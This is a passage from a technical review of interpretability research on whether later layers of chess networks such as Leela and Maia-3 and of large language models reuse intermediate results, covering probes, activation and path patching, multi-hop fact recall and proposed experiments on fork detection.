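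Comparing different tools on the same activations can help show whether a concept is missing or the tool is too weak to find it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that linear probes scored 0.98 in identifying board properties from the activations of a transformer trained on the moves of chess games. Sparse dictionaries, which break activations into separate units without using labels, scored only 0.48. Someone using only the dictionaries would have greatly underestimated how much the network encoded. Even the linear probes did less well on 6 of 15 strategy concepts, so concepts of the kind Lomasov and colleagues chose may be harder to read in general.

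The network could still be losing the feature outright, but a loss at one token wouldn't necessarily hurt its performance. In Leela, probes for the later moves of a winning line also drop sharply in accuracy at the last layer. Diogo Cruz suggests in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the output heads mainly need the next move, not the ones after it. A concept can fade because the network has finished using it, so probe accuracy could fall late even if earlier layers reused the concept.

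Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces. Accuracy for knight outposts dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns, but a probe trained on standard chess may itself have learned patterns that don't carry over.

These results are hard to apply to forks. An outpost is a lasting advantage that may not affect the next move, while a royal fork usually decides it. In AlphaZero, by contrast, mate threats became easier to decode in later layers. The decline could have started anywhere between layer 5 and layer 10, since only four layers were measured.

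### Changing the network along a pin

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the output, but this test can also mislead. Suppose two numbers in some layer describe a square, where $p$ is 1 if the piece there is pinned to its king and $k$ is 1 if the king is exposed along a line. Suppose also that the later layers ignore $p$ and lower the evaluation by $2k$. Exposed kings are common where there are pins, so say $k$ averages 0.9 in positions with a pin and 0.1 in positions without one.

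A probe for $p$ is then perfectly accurate. The usual way to build a direction for an intervention is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, which here gives $(1, 0.8)$. Adding this direction to the activations lowers the evaluation by 1.6. The whole effect comes from $k$, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses pins.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests whether pins can be decoded from the network of Ruoss and colleagues and whether the network uses them. The pin probe clearly beats a probe on piece positions alone, a probe on an untrained network and a probe trained on random labels. Moving the activations along the pin direction also changes the network's evaluation. By the usual standards, these results show that pins are both decodable and used.

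The placebo direction represents a broader fact, that a king is in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. Intervening on it changed the evaluation more than an intervention of the same size on the pin direction did. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so they barely overlap, whereas those in the invented example partly overlap. A large effect can't show that the network uses pins in particular, because a direction that doesn't represent pins had a larger one.

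The network's recommended move also rarely changed, although its evaluation often shifted from one range of expected results to another. Because this network evaluates each legal move separately, an intervention can lower the evaluations of all moves without changing their ranking. The ranking matters more for explaining how a network comes to play a fork.

The probe for pins was most accurate in a different layer from the one where intervening had the largest effect, both in the full network and in a 9-million-parameter version. This would be expected if the network uses the signal partway through its layers and leaves it in place afterwards. A probe would still find the signal in later layers, and might find it more easily there, but changing it would no longer have any effect.

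The similarity between two directions is also a poor guide to what they do. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines transformers trained on several variants of the board game Othello. A probe direction learned on one variant could alter the network's representation of a board from another variant almost as well as that variant's own direction, even where the two directions were only moderately similar. In the chess network, a direction nearly perpendicular to the intended one had more effect. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that the conclusion can also change with the experimenter's choices of what to corrupt, what to replace it with and what to measure.

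### A mating square that Leela uses

These problems make the work on look-ahead in Leela more valuable, because Jenner and colleagues changed particular squares and connections and checked that comparable changes elsewhere had much less effect. Their main example is a knight sacrifice on g6 that prepares a rook mate on h4. They count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third, after the sacrifice and Black's capture of the knight. If Leela chooses the sacrifice because of the mate, some information about h4 must affect the score of the knight move to g6.

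They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and their tiny comparison network doesn't. For each, they made an altered board by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. The alteration had to push Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% without lowering the tiny network's log odds for that move, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by more than 0.2. Among the alterations that met both conditions, they chose the one that changed the tiny network's move probabilities least.

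They then copied one square's vector at a time, in one layer at a time, from the altered run into the original run. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square (h4) in the middle layers, and g6 in the last ones. Across all the puzzles, replacing the vector of the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, replacing the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

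The knight move depends on information that is still on h4 in layer 10. The logit lens would not show this, because it scores the move from only the vectors of the knight's square and g6.

An attention head has to carry that information to g6 for it to affect the network's choice of move. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. Setting this head's attention weight from g6 to h4 to zero removes only what the head carries from h4 to g6. Doing the equivalent in every puzzle lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of them. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, the drop from removing the single weight was less than 1.5, so this connection can't be the only route.

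Jenner and colleagues also tested whether Leela computes what follows from the third move, using puzzles that continue past it. Besides its knight heads, Leela has heads that attend along bishop and rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the information that the rook heads carried from the square where the rook landed to every square except the one it came from. The log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

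Finally, they used a probe to check whether the network encodes what the third move is. They modelled its form on the way L12H12 computes its attention. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, the probability that the third move lands on square $y$ is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^T\, U^T V\, h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

where $h$ denotes the squares' vectors, $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned, and softmax turns the scores of all the squares into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela managed 15%. A random network still passes on information about where the pieces are, so this baseline shows how much the probe can work out from the board by itself. The rest has to come from what Leela learned.

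The probe alone would be no better evidence than AlphaZero's. Together with the interventions, it is good evidence that Leela stores an intermediate result on one square, moves it to another and uses it there to choose a move, which is the kind of reuse the early-reuse account requires. In the example, the result is also tactical, since it concerns a mate that becomes possible only after the sacrifice. Nobody has altered just the part of the vector that the probe reads, so it is still unclear whether L12H12 carries the identity of the third move or only a signal that something good happens on h4.

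The timing fits the early-reuse account less well. The third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and only two layers remain after L12H12 to build on the result.

The puzzle selection also favours this mechanism. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the share was 47%. In the remaining puzzles the effects are generally weaker, and for L12H12 the comparison reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more harm than removing the one.

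*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes that the results show an algorithm or a form of reasoning. This objection matters less for feature reuse, because a network could store and reuse the mating square without searching. A feature that later layers use may still not influence the final choice, and Sandmann and colleagues argue that learned preferences can override look-ahead in the same network.

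### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to the group in which the reply captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere. L12H12 matters most in that group, where patching it lowers the log odds by an average of 0.73. No head stands out when all three moves land on different squares, or when the third move recaptures on the square of the reply. For these puzzles, the evidence is closer to the distributed account, in which no single component performs the computation.

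In longer puzzles, L12H12 sometimes carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first. L12H17, in the same layer, carries more of this information in lines that don't end in mate. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead, because a probe for it does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

Two future moves can be about equally easy to decode from the same network even though only one has a demonstrated effect. Cruz found that probes identify the squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, generally peaking at layer 13. But when a reply's square differs from those of the other moves, patching it has little direct effect on Leela's choice. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same thing and weren't sure why. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that suppressing it changes nothing, the network may use it by a route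 that patching a single square doesn't reveal, or no later layer may use it at all.

Cruz also looked for positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. The moves had to start different lines, with fairly certain continuations and no overlap between the important squares. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified. When Cruz corrupted the third-move square of one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. The groups were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects were weaker than in puzzles with a single line. Still, the results suggest that what Leela computes about a later move helps determine which of two rival first moves it chooses, and does more than add to the score of a move that already ranks higher.

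## Whether later layers of language models build on earlier ones

Leela finds a mating square in its middle layers and uses it in a later one to choose a move. Researchers have looked for the same kind of reuse in language models, where the intermediate result is a fact or partial answer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first work out that the state is Texas and then use that to find Austin. If it does both in one pass, it has to work out Texas in earlier layers and Austin in later ones.

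The evidence on whether later layers of language models build on earlier ones is mixed. Measurements of whole layers suggest that the second half of a large model hardly builds on intermediate results, but experiments on two-step questions have found intermediate results that later layers do use.

### Skipping a layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, two families of language models with public weights. Most of their experiments use the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions. They ran the model once normally and once with a single layer $s$ skipped, so that the residual stream entered layer $s+1$ exactly as it had entered layer $s$. Then they measured how much this changed the contribution of each later layer $l$:

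$$E(s \to l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream in the normal run and $\bar h$ is the stream when layer $s$ is skipped. If layer $l$ normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping layer $s$ changes it by a vector of length 4, the effect is 0.4. An effect of zero means layer $l$ doesn't depend on layer $s$. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems, in case a later layer needs an earlier one only occasionally.

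Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers computed a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. But the late layers affected the model's final probabilities about as much as the early ones did. The late layers seem to make important adjustments to the prediction that depend little on one another.

A second version of the test separates a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on future ones. A language model reads from left to right, so its computation at a later token can use results from earlier tokens, but not the reverse. Csordás and colleagues picked a position in the text, skipped a layer only up to that position, and measured the effect after it. Skipping layers in the second half now had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The pattern was the same in the Llama versions with 8 and 405 billion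 parameters.

They conclude that the second half of the model refines the probabilities of the next word and doesn't compute partial results for reuse. Logit lens results are consistent with this, because the lens's predictions start to approach the model's final one at around the same depth. Layers after that point also add less to the residual stream, and their additions mostly strengthen what is already there, while many layers in the first half partly erase it.

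Some of this decline follows from the architecture. What a layer computes at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in later layers, and only four layers remain after layer 75 of 80. But the effect drops around the middle, where about forty layers remain, so having too few later layers can't be the whole explanation.

The test compares whole vectors, which is a bigger problem for the question about forks. If one signal makes up 5% of the length of a layer's output, losing it can raise the effect by only 0.05, even if the answer depends on it. A low effect therefore rules out heavy dependence between two layers, but not the reuse of one small feature.

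A third test, by Csordás and colleagues, comes closer to the experiment that would establish reuse. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer without letting the change spread through the layers in between, which isolates direct connections. They found a few strongly connected pairs of layers, some far apart, which they compare to induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text). A model can therefore contain individual mechanisms that span several layers even if its late layers, on average, depend little on one another.

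### Harder questions at the same depth

If a model solves a problem in steps, longer problems should use deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

$$d = \sum_l l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

This depth score is the same kind of average as Litman's causal centre of mass, but the weight $e_l$ comes from skipping a whole layer and measuring the effect on later tokens. The score didn't rise with difficulty in MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, or with the number of linked facts, up to four, required by questions in MQuAKE. Both tests used 20 examples at each level.

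They also tested single calculations by replacing one token's vector with an uninformative average, at one layer at a time. If a model computes 5 + 7 + 8 by adding the first two numbers before turning to the third, the 8 should matter until a later layer than the 5 and 7. In Llama, all the tokens of the arithmetic question mattered until about the middle layer, then stopped mattering at about the same layer. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but again about the same number for every step.

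The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 is an exception to the general layer pattern. Its early layers hardly build on what the model computed at previous tokens. It starts to combine that information at around layer 40, and a single layer does most of the combining. Late layers in this model do depend on many earlier ones, but its depth score also stays flat as questions get harder.

### What the extra layers of a deeper model do

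A deeper model could use its extra layers to compute things that a shallower one can't, or it could do the same work in smaller steps. To find out, Csordás and colleagues compared two models that share a vocabulary, the Qwen 2.5 versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which have 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $W$ to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error:

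$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - W_{m,l}\, h_m^{\text{1.5B}}\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}}\rVert}$$

If the deeper model did something new in its last 20 layers, no layer of the shallower model should predict them well. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway up each model. The paper infers that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

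That is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of models. Both models receive the same words and predict the same next words, so the first layers of one should resemble the first layers of the other, and likewise for the last layers, whatever happens in between. A linear map can also predict most of a vector but miss a small feature that only the deeper model computes. The result fits the stretched-copy explanation better than one in which a whole block of layers does new work, but it is weak evidence about individual features.

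Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to find out what determines a model's "effective depth". The concept comes from Csordás and colleagues and refers to the layer where a model stops composing new features and starts refining its prediction. Hu and colleagues locate this layer in three ways: where layers switch from erasing the residual stream to strengthening it, where the distance between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five words first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

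They also compared ordinary models with versions trained on the long written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K, and the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. These are the effective depths for the 32-billion-parameter models, which have 64 layers:

| Measure | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
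|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing gives way to strengthening | Base | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Reasoning-trained | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| Distance to final prediction halves | Base | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | Reasoning-trained | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| Top five words overlap | Base | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| | Reasoning-trained | 61 | 58 | 58 |

In all nine comparisons, the reasoning-trained model uses no more effective layers than the base model. Hu and colleagues attribute its better reasoning to the longer text it writes rather than to more computation per word. Across model sizes, the number of effective layers grows roughly in proportion to the total number of layers.

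The measures are unreliable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their results for the same model on the same task differ by more than ten layers. For the smallest reasoning-trained model, one measure gives an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K, but 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. The claim that difficulty makes no difference is also slightly oversimplified. In all three 14-billion-parameter models, the switch to strengthening comes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, although the much harder contest problems do not delay it further.

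*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) found that late layers also mainly refine the prediction in most of the 26 protein models it tested, including many that don't read from left to right.

### Early guesses

Refinement can still involve large changes. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the top prediction through the layers of four language models. They used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned translation of each layer's vectors into the form the output stage expects. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" or "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced nearly 80% of these early guesses.

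On multiple-choice questions, the models first moved the permitted answers (such as A, B, C and D) to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and the later layers then chose among them. Gupta and colleagues checked this by copying activations into a multiple-choice question from a task that asks whether a review is positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when the activations were copied at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied at a late one. The later layers evidently chose from whatever options they received, which is a modest form of reuse.

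Gupta and colleagues also conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions, which seems to contradict the flat depth scores. On average, words like "the" become the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs nearer layer 20. For facts whose answers are three tokens long, Pythia-6.9B settles on the first token at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

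Gupta and colleagues measure when the output stage can first decode the right word, while Csordás and colleagues measure which layers affect the rest of the computation. An easy word can be decodable early and still go through the same later processing as a hard one. Since the early layers predict common words anyway, some easy words are probably correct by chance before the model has used the context.

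### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic provide the clearest demonstration of a reused intermediate fact in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it correctly completes with "Austin". They had trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units, the same kind of tool that Monroe and colleagues used on Maia-3. They used it to trace which units influenced which others, then grouped the units by meaning.

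In the resulting graph, a group for Dallas fed a group for Texas, which, together with a group for saying the name of a capital, promoted "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas group in the real model, the Texas group weakened but the group for saying a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the units for the word "capital" weakened the group for saying a capital but hardly changed the Texas group.

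The researchers then replaced the Texas units with California units taken from the same sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a drop in the original answer would be, because almost any disturbance might stop the model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento". The later computation used whichever state it received as input.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses a shortcut that connects Dallas with Austin without going through Texas, alongside the two-step route. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes. So the experiment shows that reuse happens in a large language model, but not that it is common.

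### When the first answer comes too late

Each step needs its own layers, so a model might find the intermediate fact but have no suitable layers left for the next step. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Hopping Too Late* with 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The intermediate answer, or bridge entity, is John Lennon, and the final answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they discarded questions that a model could answer with part of the text missing, for instance from "The spouse of Imagine is" alone.

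They read the intermediate layers with Patchscopes, which copies a vector from the question into a second prompt. The second prompt lists names followed by short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. If the model replaces the placeholder with a description of John Lennon, the copied vector contained information about him. The table gives the average layer where Patchscopes first found each entity, counting only the cases where it did. On the failed questions, the model knew both facts separately but couldn't combine them.

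| Model | Total layers | Bridge entity, correct answers | Bridge entity, failures | Final answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity appears at the end of the song's title, and the final answer appears several layers later at the last word of the question. Biran and colleagues looked for information passing between these two positions, partly by blocking attention in windows of seven layers. At least one of their methods detected it in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model.

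They suggest that the model fails some questions because it identifies John Lennon too late. The early layers may store the fact about his wife, and they have already run by then. The average depths only partly support this. LLaMA 3 8B identifies the bridge entity three layers later when it fails than when it succeeds, but two of the six models identify it slightly earlier when they fail.

To test the explanation more directly, Biran and colleagues took the vector computed at a later layer, inserted it at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the pass continue from there. They call this back-patching. If the vector from layer 15 goes in at layer 5, those layers run again with its information available, so the model can use it to retrieve facts stored in layers 5 to 15. For each failed question, they tried every combination of a later source layer and an earlier target layer. Depending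 on the model, at least one combination produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of failures when they moved the vector at the end of the first step, and in 36% to 62% when they moved the one at the last word.

These percentages are an upper estimate of what back-patching can repair, because a model with 32 layers offers nearly 500 combinations of layers and a question counts as repaired if any one of them works. Some successes could come from disturbing a model that already ranked the right answer close to the top, and a control with unrelated vectors would show how many. Back-patching also gives the model more computation, so a success can't prove that the model originally failed because it computed something too late.

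### Facts that the upper layers never learned to use

The cause is easier to identify in a small model trained for the purpose. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included each fact on its own, but two-step questions built from only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions only when the second fact was among those used in two-step training questions. It failed on the others even though it had learned both facts.

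By layer 5, the model had formed a vector for the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues replaced this vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, the swap made the model answer incorrectly. Later in training, the model still answered correctly after the swap, and this improvement coincided with the ability to answer new questions. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy, which showed that the upper layers used it. By then they could use the entity's vector whichever fact it came from, as they should if the feature is reusable.

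On this account, the failures arise because the upper layers never learn to look up facts that appeared in training only on their own. For a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer works almost perfectly for single facts but clearly less well for two-step questions.

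They found that two changes greatly improved the failed cases. One was training only the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal vectors. The other was sharing weights between the bottom four layers and the top four, so that the same four layers run twice and the facts stored in the lower layers are available for the second step. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a simpler remedy for the same kind of failure, which is to add training examples in which an entity is its own answer.

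With enough suitable training data, a model can carry out longer chains of reasoning across its layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models answered questions that required up to four steps. Interventions showed that they relied on shallower layers for the first entities in the chain and deeper layers for the later ones.

### Final answers that appear first

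Ordinary language models don't always follow that order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-step questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. This wouldn't happen if the model worked through the question one step at a time.

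Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers produce likely answers from the wording of the question alone, and that later attention layers select among them. In the weaker GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last word did more damage than disturbing them at the subject of the question, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, the subject mattered much more. GPT-J apparently relies more on guessing from the wording.

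The average layer at which an answer first appears is a fragile measure, because a single appearance counts and readings from shallow layers are noisy. But the inversion for four-step questions in Llama 3 remained after Liu and colleagues applied filters against accidental appearances. The early answer might still be a guess that later computation confirms by another route, so the inversion doesn't show that the bridge entities go unused.

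### Reuse in the first half

These results conflict less than they seem. In five of the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the final answer appears on average before the network's midpoint, and in LLaMA 2 7B it appears almost exactly there. In the 80-layer model, both steps are complete by about layer 31, but the MLPs start to push the answer towards the output only at layer 68 on average. So both steps can happen almost entirely in the first half of the network, leaving the second half to refine the prediction, as Csordás and colleagues describe.

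Their flat depth scores on MQuAKE could also plausibly arise because models partly guess the answers to longer chains from the wording, so more steps needn't take more layers. Using the same question set, Liu and colleagues found that the final answer appears in earlier layers of Llama 3 when there are more steps, although GPT-J showed no steady trend. If models do guess this way, the flat scores are good evidence about how they handle these questions, but weaker evidence about whether they can build on intermediate results when no shortcut is available.

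Training seems to matter as much as architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic alone, and all of them used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that shares weights between layers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same arithmetic made only a marginal difference. The halfway boundary therefore seems to result from learning to predict general text, not from a limit of transformers. The eight-layer model of Zhang and colleagues also computes past the halfway point, performing the second step after layer 5.

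### What carries over to chess

Chess networks are more like the small, specialised models than like Llama. They are trained on only one task and, with 8 or 15 layers in total, have few spare layers.

Maia-3 and Leela also can't postpone work, because they get one pass over a fixed board. A language model that can't finish a problem in one pass can write down an intermediate result and read it again from layer 0, which is how reasoning-trained models improve without becoming deeper. Training therefore puts more pressure on the chess networks to reuse earlier layers' results within a single pass.

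The output stage is another difference, perhaps the most important. A language model learns to predict the next word at every position. At the word "Dallas", the late layers predict what comes next, which is of no use at the later word "is". That probably explains much of why late layers have so little effect on future tokens. Csordás and colleagues tested something close to this in their arithmetic models. When a model didn't have to predict the words of the question, it used more of its layers to work out the answer.

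Unlike a language model, which predicts the next word at each position, a chess network never has to predict its input. All 64 squares can contribute to the same decision until the last attention sublayer. In Leela, head L12H12 still moves decisive information between squares two layers before the end, whereas a Llama model moves very little decisive information between positions that late. Results from language models therefore don't show that the second half of Leela only refines a move it has already chosen.

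In a chess transformer, every square can attend to every other, so the split between current and future tokens has no direct equivalent. An experimenter would have to choose which squares to disturb and which to measure.

The failure that Zhang and colleagues describe could well occur in chess. Suppose the early layers learn to detect a fork that is available on the current board. To find a fork that becomes available only after an exchange of pieces, later layers would have to detect it in a position that exists only in the network's internal vectors. They have to learn this separately, and will do so only if the training positions require it. Leela's do, because the network is trained to match a search that continues past the exchange. Later layers are also less likely to lack the geometry they need than a language model's later layers are to lack a fact. Leela has heads that follow knight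 moves at nearly every depth, whereas a fact about John Lennon may be stored in only a few early layers.

Difficulty and depth seem to be as loosely connected in Maia-3 as in language models, because a higher rating shifted mates in three to later layers no more than it shifted mates in one. The early guesses of language models are also a reason for caution with the logit lens in chess. A language model can predict "the" before it has processed the context, and a chess network can similarly favour the right move in an early layer without having detected the fork. This may explain why a few forks in Litman's sample scored highly after layer 1.

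## Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

A high score for a forking move doesn't show whether any later layer used the fork, so most of the results from Maia-3 fit more than one account. The seven experiments below are meant to tell the accounts apart. The last column separates what researchers have already done elsewhere from what is only suggested here.

| Experiment | Early reuse predicts | Late computation predicts | Distributed account predicts | Status |
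|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove L2H8 but hold L5H2 and L7H12 fixed | Most of L2H8's effect disappears | Either result | Most of its effect remains | Done on language models; suggested here for these heads |
| Swap early attention between ratings | The late heads change with it | The late heads barely change | The late heads change a little | Done between versions of a language model; suggested here for ratings |
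| Make the fork an input to another move | The fork signal moves on by the middle layers | The fork signal appears just before the last attention sublayer | Each threat counts separately | Done in Leela for future moves in general; suggested here for forks |
| Erase the fork signal early | Later layers fail | There is no early signal to erase | There is no signal to erase at any depth | Related work on language models; suggested here for forks |
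| Skip whole layers | Early layers affect later ones more when there is a fork | Only layers near the end do | Every layer does, slightly | Done on language models; suggested here for chess |
| Follow units across layers | Fork units appear early and many later units read them | Fork units appear late and have few readers | Only units for single threats appear | Partly done in Maia-3 and Leela |
| Train networks of different depth and strength | Stronger networks form the fork signal earlier | The signal stays close to the output | The signal has no clear first layer | Griffiths's prediction; design suggested here |

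The late-computation account makes the least specific predictions, because a head in layer 6 that computes a fork still needs the positions of the queen and king, and it may well get them from layer 2.

### Blocking the connection from L2H8

Removing L2H8 lowers a forking move's score, but that doesn't show whether the head affects the score directly or through L5H2 and L7H12. Path patching can separate these direct and indirect effects. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the original procedure, which was used on the language model GPT-2 small. The experimenter changes one head's output, freezes all other heads at their normal outputs, and lets the MLPs and rescaling steps run again. The experimenter then feeds a later component's inputs from this run into a final run, which shows how much the connection between the head and that component matters.

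For the fork, three runs are enough. The experimenter runs the position normally and saves the outputs of L5H2 and L7H12, then runs it again without L2H8. The third run also leaves out L2H8, but sets the two later heads to their saved outputs, as though L2H8 were still there for them to read. Suppose the fork's logit drops by 0.6 in the second run and by only 0.2 in the third. Then the share that passed through the later heads is

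$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The remaining 0.2 reached the score by other routes, which include other heads and the MLPs as well as the direct one.

Holding the later heads one at a time can show whether L5H2 acts through L7H12. For example, holding only L5H2 might reduce the drop from 0.6 to 0.35, and holding only L7H12 might reduce it to 0.3. These reductions of 0.25 and 0.3 add up to 0.55, although holding both heads reduces the drop by only 0.4. If effects add, the extra 0.15 belongs to a chain from L2H8 to L5H2 to L7H12, which is counted in both single-head measurements. Such a chain would be good evidence for reuse, since the policy head can't read what L5H2 writes on the queen's square.

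The experimenter should run the test at both 700 and 2500. L2H8's total effect is the same at both, but most of it could reach the score directly at 700 and through the later heads at 2500.

The calculation assumes that the effects add, and they may not. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a patching score also includes an interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network. With $Y$ for the output, $a$ for the normal input, $a'$ for the altered one and $M$ for the component's activation, the interaction is

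$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

This has the same form as Litman's interaction term for forks. In GPT-2 small, restoring one important head in an otherwise altered run improved the result by 2.575 logits, but altering the same head in an otherwise normal run worsened it by only 0.294. The second measurement alone would make the head seem fairly unimportant.

The fork test therefore also needs the opposite run, which keeps L2H8 in place but sets the outputs of L5H2 and L7H12 to the values they had without it. If the effects add, the drop will be 0.4 logits. If the drop is only 0.1, the later heads matter much less while L2H8 is working, and the "two thirds" figure doesn't describe the connection alone.

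A large share could also arise with other heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied language models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In one model, heads that attend to the hinted answer acted through a later set of heads, but those later heads also passed on the effect of three randomly chosen heads. Two controls for this in Maia-3 would be to remove other heads from layer 2 and to hold other pairs of heads from layers 5 and 7.

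L2H8 may also be the wrong sender. *APP* (2025) describes an automated search that starts at the output, finds the heads that affect it, and then looks for earlier heads that affect those. Applied to L5H2, this search could find what the head does read, but it leaves out MLPs, where Maia-3's fork units are. A single sender may also explain only part of what L5H2 reads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested a well-known explanation in which one head feeds another, in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. The first version explained 28.2% of the later heads' effect on the model's predictions, and adding further paths raised this to 48.6%.

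### Swapping skill levels

The growth of L5H2 and L7H12 with rating may come from changes in the early layers, or these heads may respond to the rating directly. To find out, an experimenter can run the same position at ratings 700 and 2500, insert the activations of the heads in layers 0 to 2 from the 700 run into the 2500 run, and then do the reverse.

Swapping the whole residual stream would not tell the accounts apart. Monroe and colleagues use 256 of the 352 numbers that describe each square at the input to encode the two players' ratings. Later layers read only the residual stream, so replacing it on all 64 squares makes the rest of the pass identical to the run at 700, whether the swap happens after layer 0 or after layer 6.

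Swapping the outputs of single heads is better, but some of the rating still comes along. In layer 0, every square's vector is roughly a board part $b_j$ plus the same rating part $r$. Since a head's attention weights add up to 1, its output is

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}(b_j + r)W^V = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, b_j W^V + r W^V$$

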